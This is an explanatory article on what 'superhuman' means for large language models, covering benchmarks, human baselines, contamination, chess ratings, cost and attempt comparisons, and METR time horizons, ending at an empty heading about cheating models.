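# Whether large language models exceed human ability, and what "superhuman" should mean for them

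## Language models and the tests that compare them with people

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training rather than by hand. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems, and researchers compare them with people by giving both the same exams, puzzles and professional work. The models now score higher than most people who take them on many of these tests, but they still fail at some tasks that almost anyone can do. Reports of the high scores often use the word "superhuman". AI researchers had earlier applied the word to programs that play games, where it had a fairly exact meaning, but its meaning is much less exact when applied to language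 models.

### How developers make a model and run it

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Developers collect a very large body of text (web pages, books, computer code) and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of this text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the model will give that token a higher probability in similar contexts. The error is measured by the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the whole body of text. Pretraining takes much of the data and computing time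 that go into a model.

Pretraining doesn't target any particular skill, but predicting text well requires many. A model needs some geography to continue "The capital of Mongolia is" correctly, and being able to add helps it predict the last line of a worked sum. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, put the amount of training text at over a trillion words, more than 10,000 times what a person has encountered by adolescence.

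Developers can forecast a model's loss more easily than its skills. According to Bowman, OpenAI predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small trial models that together used about 0.1% of the final model's resources. Developers have no similar way to predict which tasks a model will be able to do. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had been widely available for months before people found that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning. Developers therefore have to test a model to learn what it can do, which is one reason the field has so many tests.

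A model that has only been pretrained continues instructions instead of following them. Given "Write a letter to my landlord", it may well add a second request of the same sort, as if the first came from a list of writing exercises. Developers correct this by training the model on good answers written by people, and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and training strengthens the behaviour they prefer. Since about 2024, the leading developers have also trained models on a large scale on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematical problem or a programming task many times, and a program checks the final result or runs the code against tests. Training then strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct result, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

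Bowman gives two reasons why a system that learns from human writing need not stop at the human level. A model has far more text to memorise and combine than any person has, and reinforcement learning can reward a good answer without a human demonstration of one, as it did for the programs that overtook people at Go. Training on checkable answers strengthens the second reason, but only in subjects where someone can write the checker. By 2022, language models already appeared to be much better than people at guessing the next word of a text, which is the task pretraining teaches but has little commercial value in itself.

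A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and on its own the model can only turn one text into another. Most serious work happens inside a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, a model looking for a fault in a program can only read the code and guess if it has no harness. With one, it can ask the harness to run the program, read the error message, change a line and try again. It can also keep notes outside the limited amount of text it can take in at once. A test score therefore measures the model and its harness together.

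Even the wording of a request can affect whether a model succeeds. The instruction to "think step by step" let some models succeed at whole categories of problems that they otherwise failed. Bowman therefore cautions against concluding that a model lacks a skill because it failed in one set-up, or that it has the skill because it succeeded once, especially if somebody picked that success for a demonstration.

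### Benchmarks, human baselines and contamination

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for some years the most common benchmark, is a long multiple-choice test on subjects from law to physics, scored by the percentage of correct answers.

A human baseline is the score that a particular group of people got on the test given to the model. For MMLU, Mollick's essay *Superhuman?* (2024) gives baselines of 35% for non-specialists and about 90% for experts in their own fields. A model that scores 60% is therefore well above the non-specialist baseline but well below the expert one.

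Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If a model was pretrained on a web page of old bar exam questions and answers, it may answer those questions correctly by recalling the page rather than reasoning about law. Human candidates also practise on past papers, but the exam they sit is new to them. It is hard to be sure that an exam is new to a model trained on much of the public web. Even similar questions in the training data can be a problem, because a model can memorise a strategy that works for one type of question and fails on others.

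The human baseline can mislead as badly as the questions. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass. A later paper found several faults in that comparison with human candidates. Mollick reports that the paper placed GPT-4 at the 69th percentile of all candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed. The last figure would make GPT-4 a slightly below-average new lawyer, to the extent that an exam can measure a lawyer's ability. MMLU scores are also hard to interpret. Some of the questions contain errors, so a perfect score may be out of reach, and nobody knows whether going from 84% to 85% is as hard as going from 40% to 41%.

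Another way to test models is to let them compete. On the Arena Leaderboard, a public website, a visitor types a request, sees the answers of two models and picks the better one. The site has converted more than a million of these choices into ratings, using a method taken from chess. For ten models that Mollick checked, these ratings correlated at 0.89 with MMLU scores, so the two methods seem to measure something in common. But the ratings only rank models against each other and include no human baseline.

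### Chess

Chess players have used Elo ratings for decades. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, the formula for A's expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10^((R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise.

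In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion later that year, played 32 chess computers at the same time in Hamburg and beat them all. In 1996, as champion, he lost the first game of a six-game match against Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, but won the match 4–2. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½. That match is rather thin evidence for the usual claim that computers passed people at chess in 1997, because one special machine beat one man by a single point, under conditions that some observers thought favoured the machine. Three matches against commercially available programs in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. Programs on ordinary desktop computers settled the matter by winning decisively in 2005 and 2006, the second time against the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Nobody has held a major match of this kind since. For a while a strong player with a program could still do better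 than the program alone, but by about 2016 that advantage was disappearing too.

Chess engines (programs that play chess) now have much higher ratings than the best human players. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, is at 2804 in ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), his lowest since November 2010. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a post on a computer-chess forum, rates the engine Stockfish 18 at 3804 in games with little thinking time. An engine's rating depends on who measures it and how. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the leading engine 3829 on one list and 4101 on another, both for forms of chess with shuffled starting positions.

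Chess programs on mobile phones can beat the strongest players alive, but the size of the gap between engines and people is uncertain. An Elo rating has meaning only among players who play each other, directly or through common opponents. Today's engines play almost exclusively against engines, so human and engine ratings do not share one scale. If they did, a gap of 1,000 points would mean that Carlsen could expect about one point from 317 games.

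Several features make chess this easy to judge. Players have one task, to win the game, and can all be ranked on one scale. People and computers can play each other directly, so no examiner has to decide whose moves were better. Both follow the same rules, which were fixed long before any computer played.

### Games that are less clear

Go is a board game with far more possible positions than chess. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, overtook the best professionals in 2016 and 2017, and some masters concluded that they were further from perfect play than they had believed. Yet strong Go programs that beat the best players in normal games also lose to certain odd tactics that would not work on a competent human.

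Dota 2 and StarCraft II do not belong with chess and Go on lists of games that computers have conquered, though they often appear there. In Dota 2, two teams of five choose heroes, which are characters with different powers. OpenAI's system beat the reigning world champions in a best-of-three match in 2019 and won over 99% of its games against the public. But the players could choose from only a small part of the game's heroes, and much of the difficulty of Dota 2 lies in how the heroes combine. The match therefore does not show how well the system would have played the full game. In StarCraft II, a real-time war game, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league, the top rank of the public ladder, also in 2019. That placed it above nearly all players, but not above the best. A player whom DeepMind quoted at the time admired its precision but said that it did not feel superhuman, since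 a person could in theory play that way.

So even with a scoreboard, a headline about a machine's victory can leave out the restriction that decides what the victory means.

### From games to language

Most uses of language lack the features that make chess easy to judge. Mollick describes an experiment in which actors played patients and exchanged live text messages with either one of 20 primary care doctors or a medical language model from Google. Doctors who rated the consultations put the model ahead on 28 of 32 characteristics and level on the other four. The actors preferred it on 24 of 26. This is strong evidence about consultations by text message. But the result depends on raters' judgement rather than a definite outcome like checkmate, and a reader who wants a single verdict has to decide how much each of the 32 characteristics counts. The experimenters also had to choose the rules,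 and their use of text messages left out the physical examination and much else that a doctor does in a working day.

Persuasion is even harder to score. A system might be better than any human fundraiser at getting five dollars from a stranger and worse than an ordinary friend at talking someone into treatment for an addiction. Some uses of language are closer to chess in having clear results. A computer program passes or fails its tests, and software can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language.

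Mollick uses "superhuman" for performance better than most humans, or even most experts. A chess player would find that too weak, since every grandmaster is better than most humans at chess, and would expect the word to mean better than every human. Both uses are acceptable, but a claim can be true in one sense and false in the other, and speakers seldom say which they mean. Three questions apply to any claim that a model is superhuman, and people had to answer them for chess too.

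The first question is which people the system is better than. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, 50 people played against 50 chess programs in a tournament in The Hague. The programs scored 151½ points and the people 148½, but a person had the best individual result, winning all six games.

The conditions of the comparison also matter. A program eliminated Kasparov from an official tournament in 1994, three years before Deep Blue won its match, but the games were rapid chess, in which each side has little time to think.

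"Superhuman" can describe ability at one task or at many. A chess engine that no human can beat needs new training to handle a major rule change, and it cannot write a letter. A language model can attempt almost anything that people do in writing, and how well it does compared with them may vary by task.

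## Better than which people

Researchers have compared AI systems with groups as different as ordinary adults and whole professions working together. The same AI score can be higher than one group's and lower than another's.

### Individuals, teams and pools

Average adults are the easiest group to outperform in any subject that takes years of study, because most adults have never studied it. Researchers still have to decide who counts as average, and several have done so while trying to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and reporting the percentage it outperforms.

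Trained professionals are harder to beat, and they are usually the relevant comparison for paid work such as reading X-rays. A comparison can narrow further to the top tenth or hundredth of a profession, and then to the best person alive. Chess has an official ranking that identifies that person, but most occupations, including tax law, have no comparable ranking.

A team may do better than its best member, but the size of the gain depends on how the members combine their answers. Suppose five people each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. If they go with the majority answer, they score 94%. If a question counts as solved whenever at least one of them got it right, they score 99.97%. A real team could use the majority answer but could not reach 99.97% unaided, because when its members disagree, they don't know which of them is right.

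The most demanding comparison is with all people pooled together, with each question going to whoever knows it best. Nobody has tested such a pool, but some researchers set a bar about as high for artificial superintelligence (ASI). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines an ASI as a system that would reliably outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Without that limit, they could match any machine by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. The same researchers call current models "already superhuman in many respects", so their bar for "superhuman" is much lower than their bar for ASI.

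### Percentiles and four radiologists

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" turn some of these classes into a scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, define five levels of performance above "No AI":

| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
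| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than 100% of people |

The percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The scale applies separately to narrow systems, which do one task or a limited set, and to general ones. Among narrow systems, Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue at Level 4 and the chess engine Stockfish at Level 5. In 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its competitors at Level 1 as general systems but rated them Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

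The scale is harder to apply outside chess. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. (CheXNet is an image classifier, not a language model.) They compared it with four radiologists at Stanford University, who had between 4 and 28 years of experience, on 420 images. The measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P*, the precision, is the share of the images a reader flags that really show pneumonia, and *R*, the recall, is the share of the images showing pneumonia that the reader flags. To decide which images "really" showed pneumonia, the researchers used the readers' own labels. They scored CheXNet against each of the four radiologists in turn and averaged the results, and they scored each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. The numbers therefore measure agreement among readers. A radiologist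 who correctly spotted a case that everyone else missed would lose points for it.

CheXNet scored 0.435. The four radiologists scored 0.442, 0.383, 0.365 and 0.356, an average of 0.387. CheXNet beat three of them, and its lead over their average was statistically significant. The paper's title calls the system "radiologist-level" and its abstract claims a level "exceeding practicing radiologists", but the result supports only the claim that it beat the average of these four.

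CheXNet beat three of four radiologists, which would put it at the 75th percentile of skilled adults and make it Competent. Among all adults it would presumably be above the 99th percentile, because fewer than one adult in a hundred is a radiologist. It was not Superhuman, because one radiologist scored higher, but that radiologist's 0.442 and CheXNet's 0.435 are so close that their order could easily be luck.

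Four radiologists are also too few to establish a system's percentile. A system that beats a fraction *q* of all radiologists has a 4*q*³(1 − *q*) chance of beating exactly three of four chosen at random. That chance is 25% at the median and 29% at the 90th percentile, so the result barely helps to distinguish a Competent system from an Expert one. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of radiologists are better, a system would have to beat every one of 299 randomly chosen radiologists, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. No sample can show that it beats all radiologists. Burnell and colleagues mention the best score in a sample as a stronger test than the 99th percentile, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

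On most professional tasks, their 99th percentile is also a much lower bar than Level 4. A representative sample of adults with a secondary education contains very few radiologists, so a mediocre radiologist would rank near the top.

### One set of scores, several headlines

Whether a model counts as superhuman can depend on which people it is compared with, even when nobody disputes the scores. Suppose one specialist from each of five fields takes a test covering all five. Each scores 90 in their own field and 30 in the other four, for an average of (90 + 4 × 30) / 5 = 42. The average adult, who knows as little about each field as a specialist from another one, scores 30 in all five. A model that scores 80 in every field beats the average adult and every specialist's overall average, but scores below each specialist in that specialist's own field.

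| Comparison class | People | Model | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 30 | 80 | AI far ahead of the public |
| Best individual, whole test | 42 | 80 | AI nearly doubles the score of top experts |
| Specialist, own field | 90 | 80 | AI trails experts in every field |
| Team of four specialists | 78 | 80 | AI edges past expert team |
| All five specialists pooled | 90 | 80 | Human knowledge still beats AI |

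The scores for the team and the pool assume that each question goes to the member who knows the field, if there is one. A team of *k* specialists then scores 30 + 12*k*, so the model beats any team of up to four but loses to the full team of five. If the five voted instead, the four who did not know the answer could outvote the one who did.

All five headlines would be accurate, but they matter to different readers. The 42 matters to someone who has to hire one person for work across all five fields, while the 90 matters to a hospital that can refer each patient to the right specialist.

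Human scores on real tests also depend on who takes them. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 81.2% in one study and 69.7% in another, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection of published human baselines. Highly skilled people who had or were studying for a PhD in a different field scored 21.9%.

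### A mathematics competition with two human scores

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems. Its 2025 version had 300, ranging from undergraduate level to problems that Fields Medal winners find challenging. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, held a competition at MIT to obtain a human baseline. About forty people took part, including exceptional undergraduates and subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Seven problems were accessible to strong undergraduates, and the other sixteen were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory.

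The teams generally solved about three to six problems each (13% to 26%), with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, solved five (22%). If a problem counts as solved when at least one team solved it, the teams solved eight (about 35%), including all five that the model solved.

The model therefore beat the average team by less than one problem, lost to the strongest teams by about one and lost to the pool by three. With only 23 problems, the lead over the average team means little. Epoch AI considered both the average and the pooled score misleading. No team had an expert in all four advanced subjects, so the average probably understates how well a team with the right knowledge would do. But the pool had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one, so the comparison with the pool's 35% favors the humans. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score for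 the competition would be about 20% to 30%, a range that contains the model's score.

Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath, so people should do better on the full benchmark. Reweighting the results by difficulty to correct for this raised the team average to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, and it had actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, so Epoch AI doubted the method. It concluded that AI was not yet "unambiguously superhuman" on FrontierMath but probably soon would be. Models have since scored far higher than o4-mini.

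The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab later listed the pooled 35% as the score of a "committee of domain experts", but the eight teams never conferred with one another, and roughly half the members of most teams were undergraduates. The Lab used this and other published scores to place groups of people and models on one scale of ability. It found that on technical and scientific benchmarks, the best models overtook average people in late 2022, highly educated non-specialists in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025. Committees of experts and top performers still ranked above GPT-5, which was the strongest model in the Lab's data but is no longer among the strongest available.

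That ordering holds only because the Lab left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With those included, the average person came out above the experts, because the groups had taken different tests. Ordinary people had mostly answered common-sense questions, which are easy for them and have historically been hard for models, while experts had mostly answered difficult science questions. Most groups also had only two to four scores each. The crossing dates are therefore rough, and they apply only to the kind of test the Lab kept.

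### How human baselines go wrong

Choosing a comparison class helps little if the people tested don't represent it well. Some baselines rest on a single person. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 40% for one doctoral student in computer science and 90% for one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The figure of about 90% for experts on MMLU is an estimate from the MMLU paper, not a score that a group of experts obtained.

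Larger groups bring other problems, as SuperGLUE shows. It is a collection of ten English language tasks, published in 2019, most of which involve judging or answering questions about short texts. In January 2021 DeBERTa, a Microsoft model, reached an overall score of 90.3, against a human baseline of 89.8. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, described the "rapid emergence" of systems with human-level performance on the benchmark. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) later examined where the human scores came from. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) It noted that IBM had tested its chess and quiz programs against champions, whereas language researchers often estimated their human baseline naively or vaguely.

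On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only 3% to 40% of the test questions, while systems answered all of them. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, people answered 100 of 3,245 questions and scored 89.0, while the best of the leading systems scored 92.4. A sample of 100 questions gives the human score a margin of error of about six points either way, which is more than the system's 3.4-point lead. Averaging over all ten tasks cuts the margin to roughly one point, still more than DeBERTa's half-point lead.

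The answer keys also contained errors. One BoolQ item asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is yes. A question in another task asks what affects the motion of an object, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader loses points on such items, but a system can lose fewer because it trains on many examples from the same source and can learn the labellers' habits.

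Some evidence suggests that this made a difference. In a study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions on which five people hired to label the answers all agreed. Declerck and colleagues report that this widened the gap between people and systems by more than three points on average. On some tasks, the systems scored lower on these clear questions than on the full test.

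Some questions may have no right answer. In a SuperGLUE task called WiC, people decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The critics put six such pairs to 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen, and on three of them the majority disagreed with the official answer. On one of these, 18 of the 25 thought that "picture" meant the same in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", but the official answer was that it did not. Six pairs chosen as examples cannot show how common such items are, but they give some reason to doubt that WiC's human score of 80% marks a limit of human understanding.

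The annotators' pay varied between tasks, which gave them uneven reasons to try hard. It ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on six other tasks. MultiRC's creators never declared what they paid, and people got 18.2% of simple true-or-false judgements wrong on that task. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some scores, though they did not test this by paying people more. Training also varied. Workers on some tasks practised on 20 or 30 examples with guidelines, while the WiC annotators were not dictionary specialists and had no list of meanings to consult.

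Some faults made people look better. On most tasks the human score came from a majority vote, which usually beats the average voter, and on six tasks only workers who scored at or above the median in training could take part. WiC instead averaged individual scores. The 89.8 therefore doesn't describe any one comparison class, because it mixes individuals with voting groups and ordinary workers with selected ones.

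Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, and no proper evidence that people were still better. They were judging specialised systems trained for these particular tasks. They left out ChatGPT because it was still well below the human baselines, scoring 58% on a task of choosing plausible causes and effects where people scored 100%. The study therefore does not show what models can do in 2026, but its criticisms of how researchers test people can apply to any benchmark, however good the model.

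### Reporting who took the test

Declerck and colleagues asked benchmark creators to report how many people they hired, those people's backgrounds and pay, and how individual answers were turned into a human score. They also wanted every individual answer published, so that others could calculate the best person's score or the average. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, Wei and colleagues found in 2025 that existing human baselines were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI, and they offered a checklist for better ones. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and systems the same tasks, instructions and tools.

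The standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) extends such rules to the reports that developers publish with new models, covering tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. To meet it in full, a developer must state how many people provided the baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and under what conditions they worked. A baseline in the original benchmark paper does not count unless the developer repeats it in the model's own report.

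Developers have only partly followed the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with it. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were in none of the reports. The comparison covered the reporting of tests in general, not just human baselines, and the reports are now more than a year old.

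Some recent benchmark papers disclose more about their human participants. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested twelve high-school students, twelve doctoral students and twelve IT engineers. It reports a time limit of about five hours and lists the permitted aids, which included calculators and dictionaries but not search engines or chatbots. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether a model playing a character stays consistent under questioning, paid 63 people $30 each and stopped recruiting when the human averages stabilized. It acknowledges that participants were found through other participants, so the group may not represent the wider population.

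These two papers do not show how common good reporting has become, and a fully reported comparison group can still be too small. Even if the twelve doctoral students in *AwarenessBench* were a random sample, a model that beat all of them could be worse than about a fifth of doctoral students, by the same calculation that gives 299 radiologists for the 99th percentile.

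## What makes a comparison with people fair

A comparison between people and a model can be unfair even when the developer fully describes the human participants. The two sides may have different amounts of time and money, different tools and different numbers of attempts, and one side may have seen the questions before. Most of these conditions have no neutral setting, so what counts as fair depends on the comparison's purpose.

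### Time and money

An equal time limit can favor models because they work much faster than people. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments, people and models could submit preliminary solutions and see the scores. People had eight hours, which left them little time to act on the scores. Models could submit many slightly different solutions and keep the best. That may not matter to an employer who only wants a good program, but a researcher testing whether the model has better ideas than a person should limit both to the same number of submissions.

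Money matters for a similar reason. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 took ARC-AGI-1, a test made of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored only 5%. The organisation that runs the test published o3's results on 100 puzzles kept off the public web, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

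| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle. The larger run therefore cost about 900 times as much as human labour. It used 172 times as much computing as the smaller run and scored 12 percentage points higher.

Even the cost is uncertain, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize first estimated that the larger run cost about $3,000 per puzzle. *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*, published by Tom's Guide, reported a later estimate ten times as high. The $4,560 in the table is based on the price of o3-pro, a related model.

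On a public set of 400 similar puzzles, o3 scored 82.8% with six attempts and 91.5% with 1,024, while workers hired online averaged about 64%. o3 was more accurate than the average worker but much worse value for money. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from both systems in the table, and according to The Decoder it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. Later models have solved these puzzles more accurately and for less than a person costs.

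### Attempts

Repeated attempts can make the same model look almost perfect or almost useless. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

and the chance that all of them succeed is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, the chance of at least one success is 97% and the chance of ten successes is 0.0006%. Researchers call the two measures pass@*k* and pass^*k*.

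The 97% figure matters when someone can easily recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with software that checks formal proofs can let a model fail nine times and keep the tenth attempt. Someone trying to break into a computer system also needs only one success. In payroll and prescribing, every result has to be right because it goes straight into use. If a model handles each invoice correctly 98% of the time, it has a 72% chance of getting through 16 invoices without a mistake (0.98<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.72). The same calculation applies to one job with 16 steps if a mistake at any step ruins the result.

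In ARC-AGI-1, a solver can partly check a proposed rule by testing it on the puzzle's own examples. According to ARC Prize, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt used this to score 43% with GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 programs for each puzzle. Most wrong programs fail on the examples, so nobody had to read them all. Without such a check, extra attempts mainly give the user more answers to choose from.

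In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A model might always solve three puzzles in ten and never solve the other seven. Its average score would still be 30%, but giving it ten attempts at each puzzle wouldn't help it solve any more of them. Developers therefore have to measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly, because they can't calculate it from the average score alone.

One way to compare people and models fairly is to include the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and checking answers is free, the expected cost of a solution is *c*/*p*. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time costs about $3.33 per solved puzzle, which is less than a person who charges $5 and always succeeds. If checking each answer costs another $2, the model costs $10 per solved puzzle, while the person costs $7 even if their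 work is checked too.

### Tools and earlier exposure

A test without tools can handicap either side. An accountant normally has a spreadsheet, and a model without a harness can't run the code it writes. If the question is who would do a job better, both should have the tools they would use at work, and the report should name them. The choice of tools can greatly affect the result. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from ARC Prize, one model's score varies widely with the harness.

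Earlier exposure is harder to equalise. OpenAI had trained the version of o3 in the table on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. This was allowed, and the scored puzzles were different, but a person taking the test for the first time has had no such practice. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't say how much the practice helped. Exposure seems to have mattered a lot for GPT-4 in physics. On SciEval, a science benchmark, it correctly answered 65% of the publicly available physics questions but only 26% of the newly generated ones.

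The choice of questions can also put models at a disadvantage. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Its creators tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*). OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the exam came out in early 2025. That score was low partly because of this selection, which would not have lowered a human score on the same questions.

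### Measuring tasks by human time

Some researchers make human time part of the measure instead of fixing one time limit. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts who are given time *t* on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at tasks like recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at tasks like sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at tasks like supervising large projects and making scientific discoveries. Ngo chose experts because most people have little experience of most tasks. The time limit applies to the experts but not to the system.

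Ngo also extends the definition to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any *n* people working together for time *t*, and he thinks of superintelligence as roughly a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

A commenter on Ngo's post objected that an expert's one-second answer may rest on years of work. The physicist Edward Witten, for example, could immediately answer many questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI of the time. Ngo replied that questions chosen to fit one expert's research are an unfair sample, and that the research itself should count as a long task. The commenter's second objection is harder to answer. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the designer has to develop new concepts along the way. Ngo agreed that models would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, but he expected the gaps to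 be smaller than one might otherwise think.

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures something similar, mainly on software tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR first has people do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

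*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the task's human time and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It has nothing to do with how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model might finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

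A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. METR's first estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 14½ hours at 50% success but only 63 minutes at 80%. Those two figures give a *β* of about 0.53, and the same curve reaches 98% success only at tasks of about half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation and may be quite far off, but a user who needs reliable work clearly can't rely on the 14½-hour figure. The horizon also doesn't reflect how the model fails, since a program that visibly crashes and one with a hidden fault each count as one failure.

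The fit is also weak when the model fails too few tasks, because METR needs both failed and solved tasks to see where success falls off. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's later estimate of 12 hours therefore had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

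The human times are uncertain as well. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

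It also matters whose time METR measures. Naam, a critic of these forecasts, points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the times come from generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. He also argues that real work is messier than METR's tasks. At 80% success, he puts the horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports better results at lower reliability, estimating that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These figures are only loosely comparable with METR's, because the models and the ways of estimating human time differ,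 but they are a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI.

### When the model cheats

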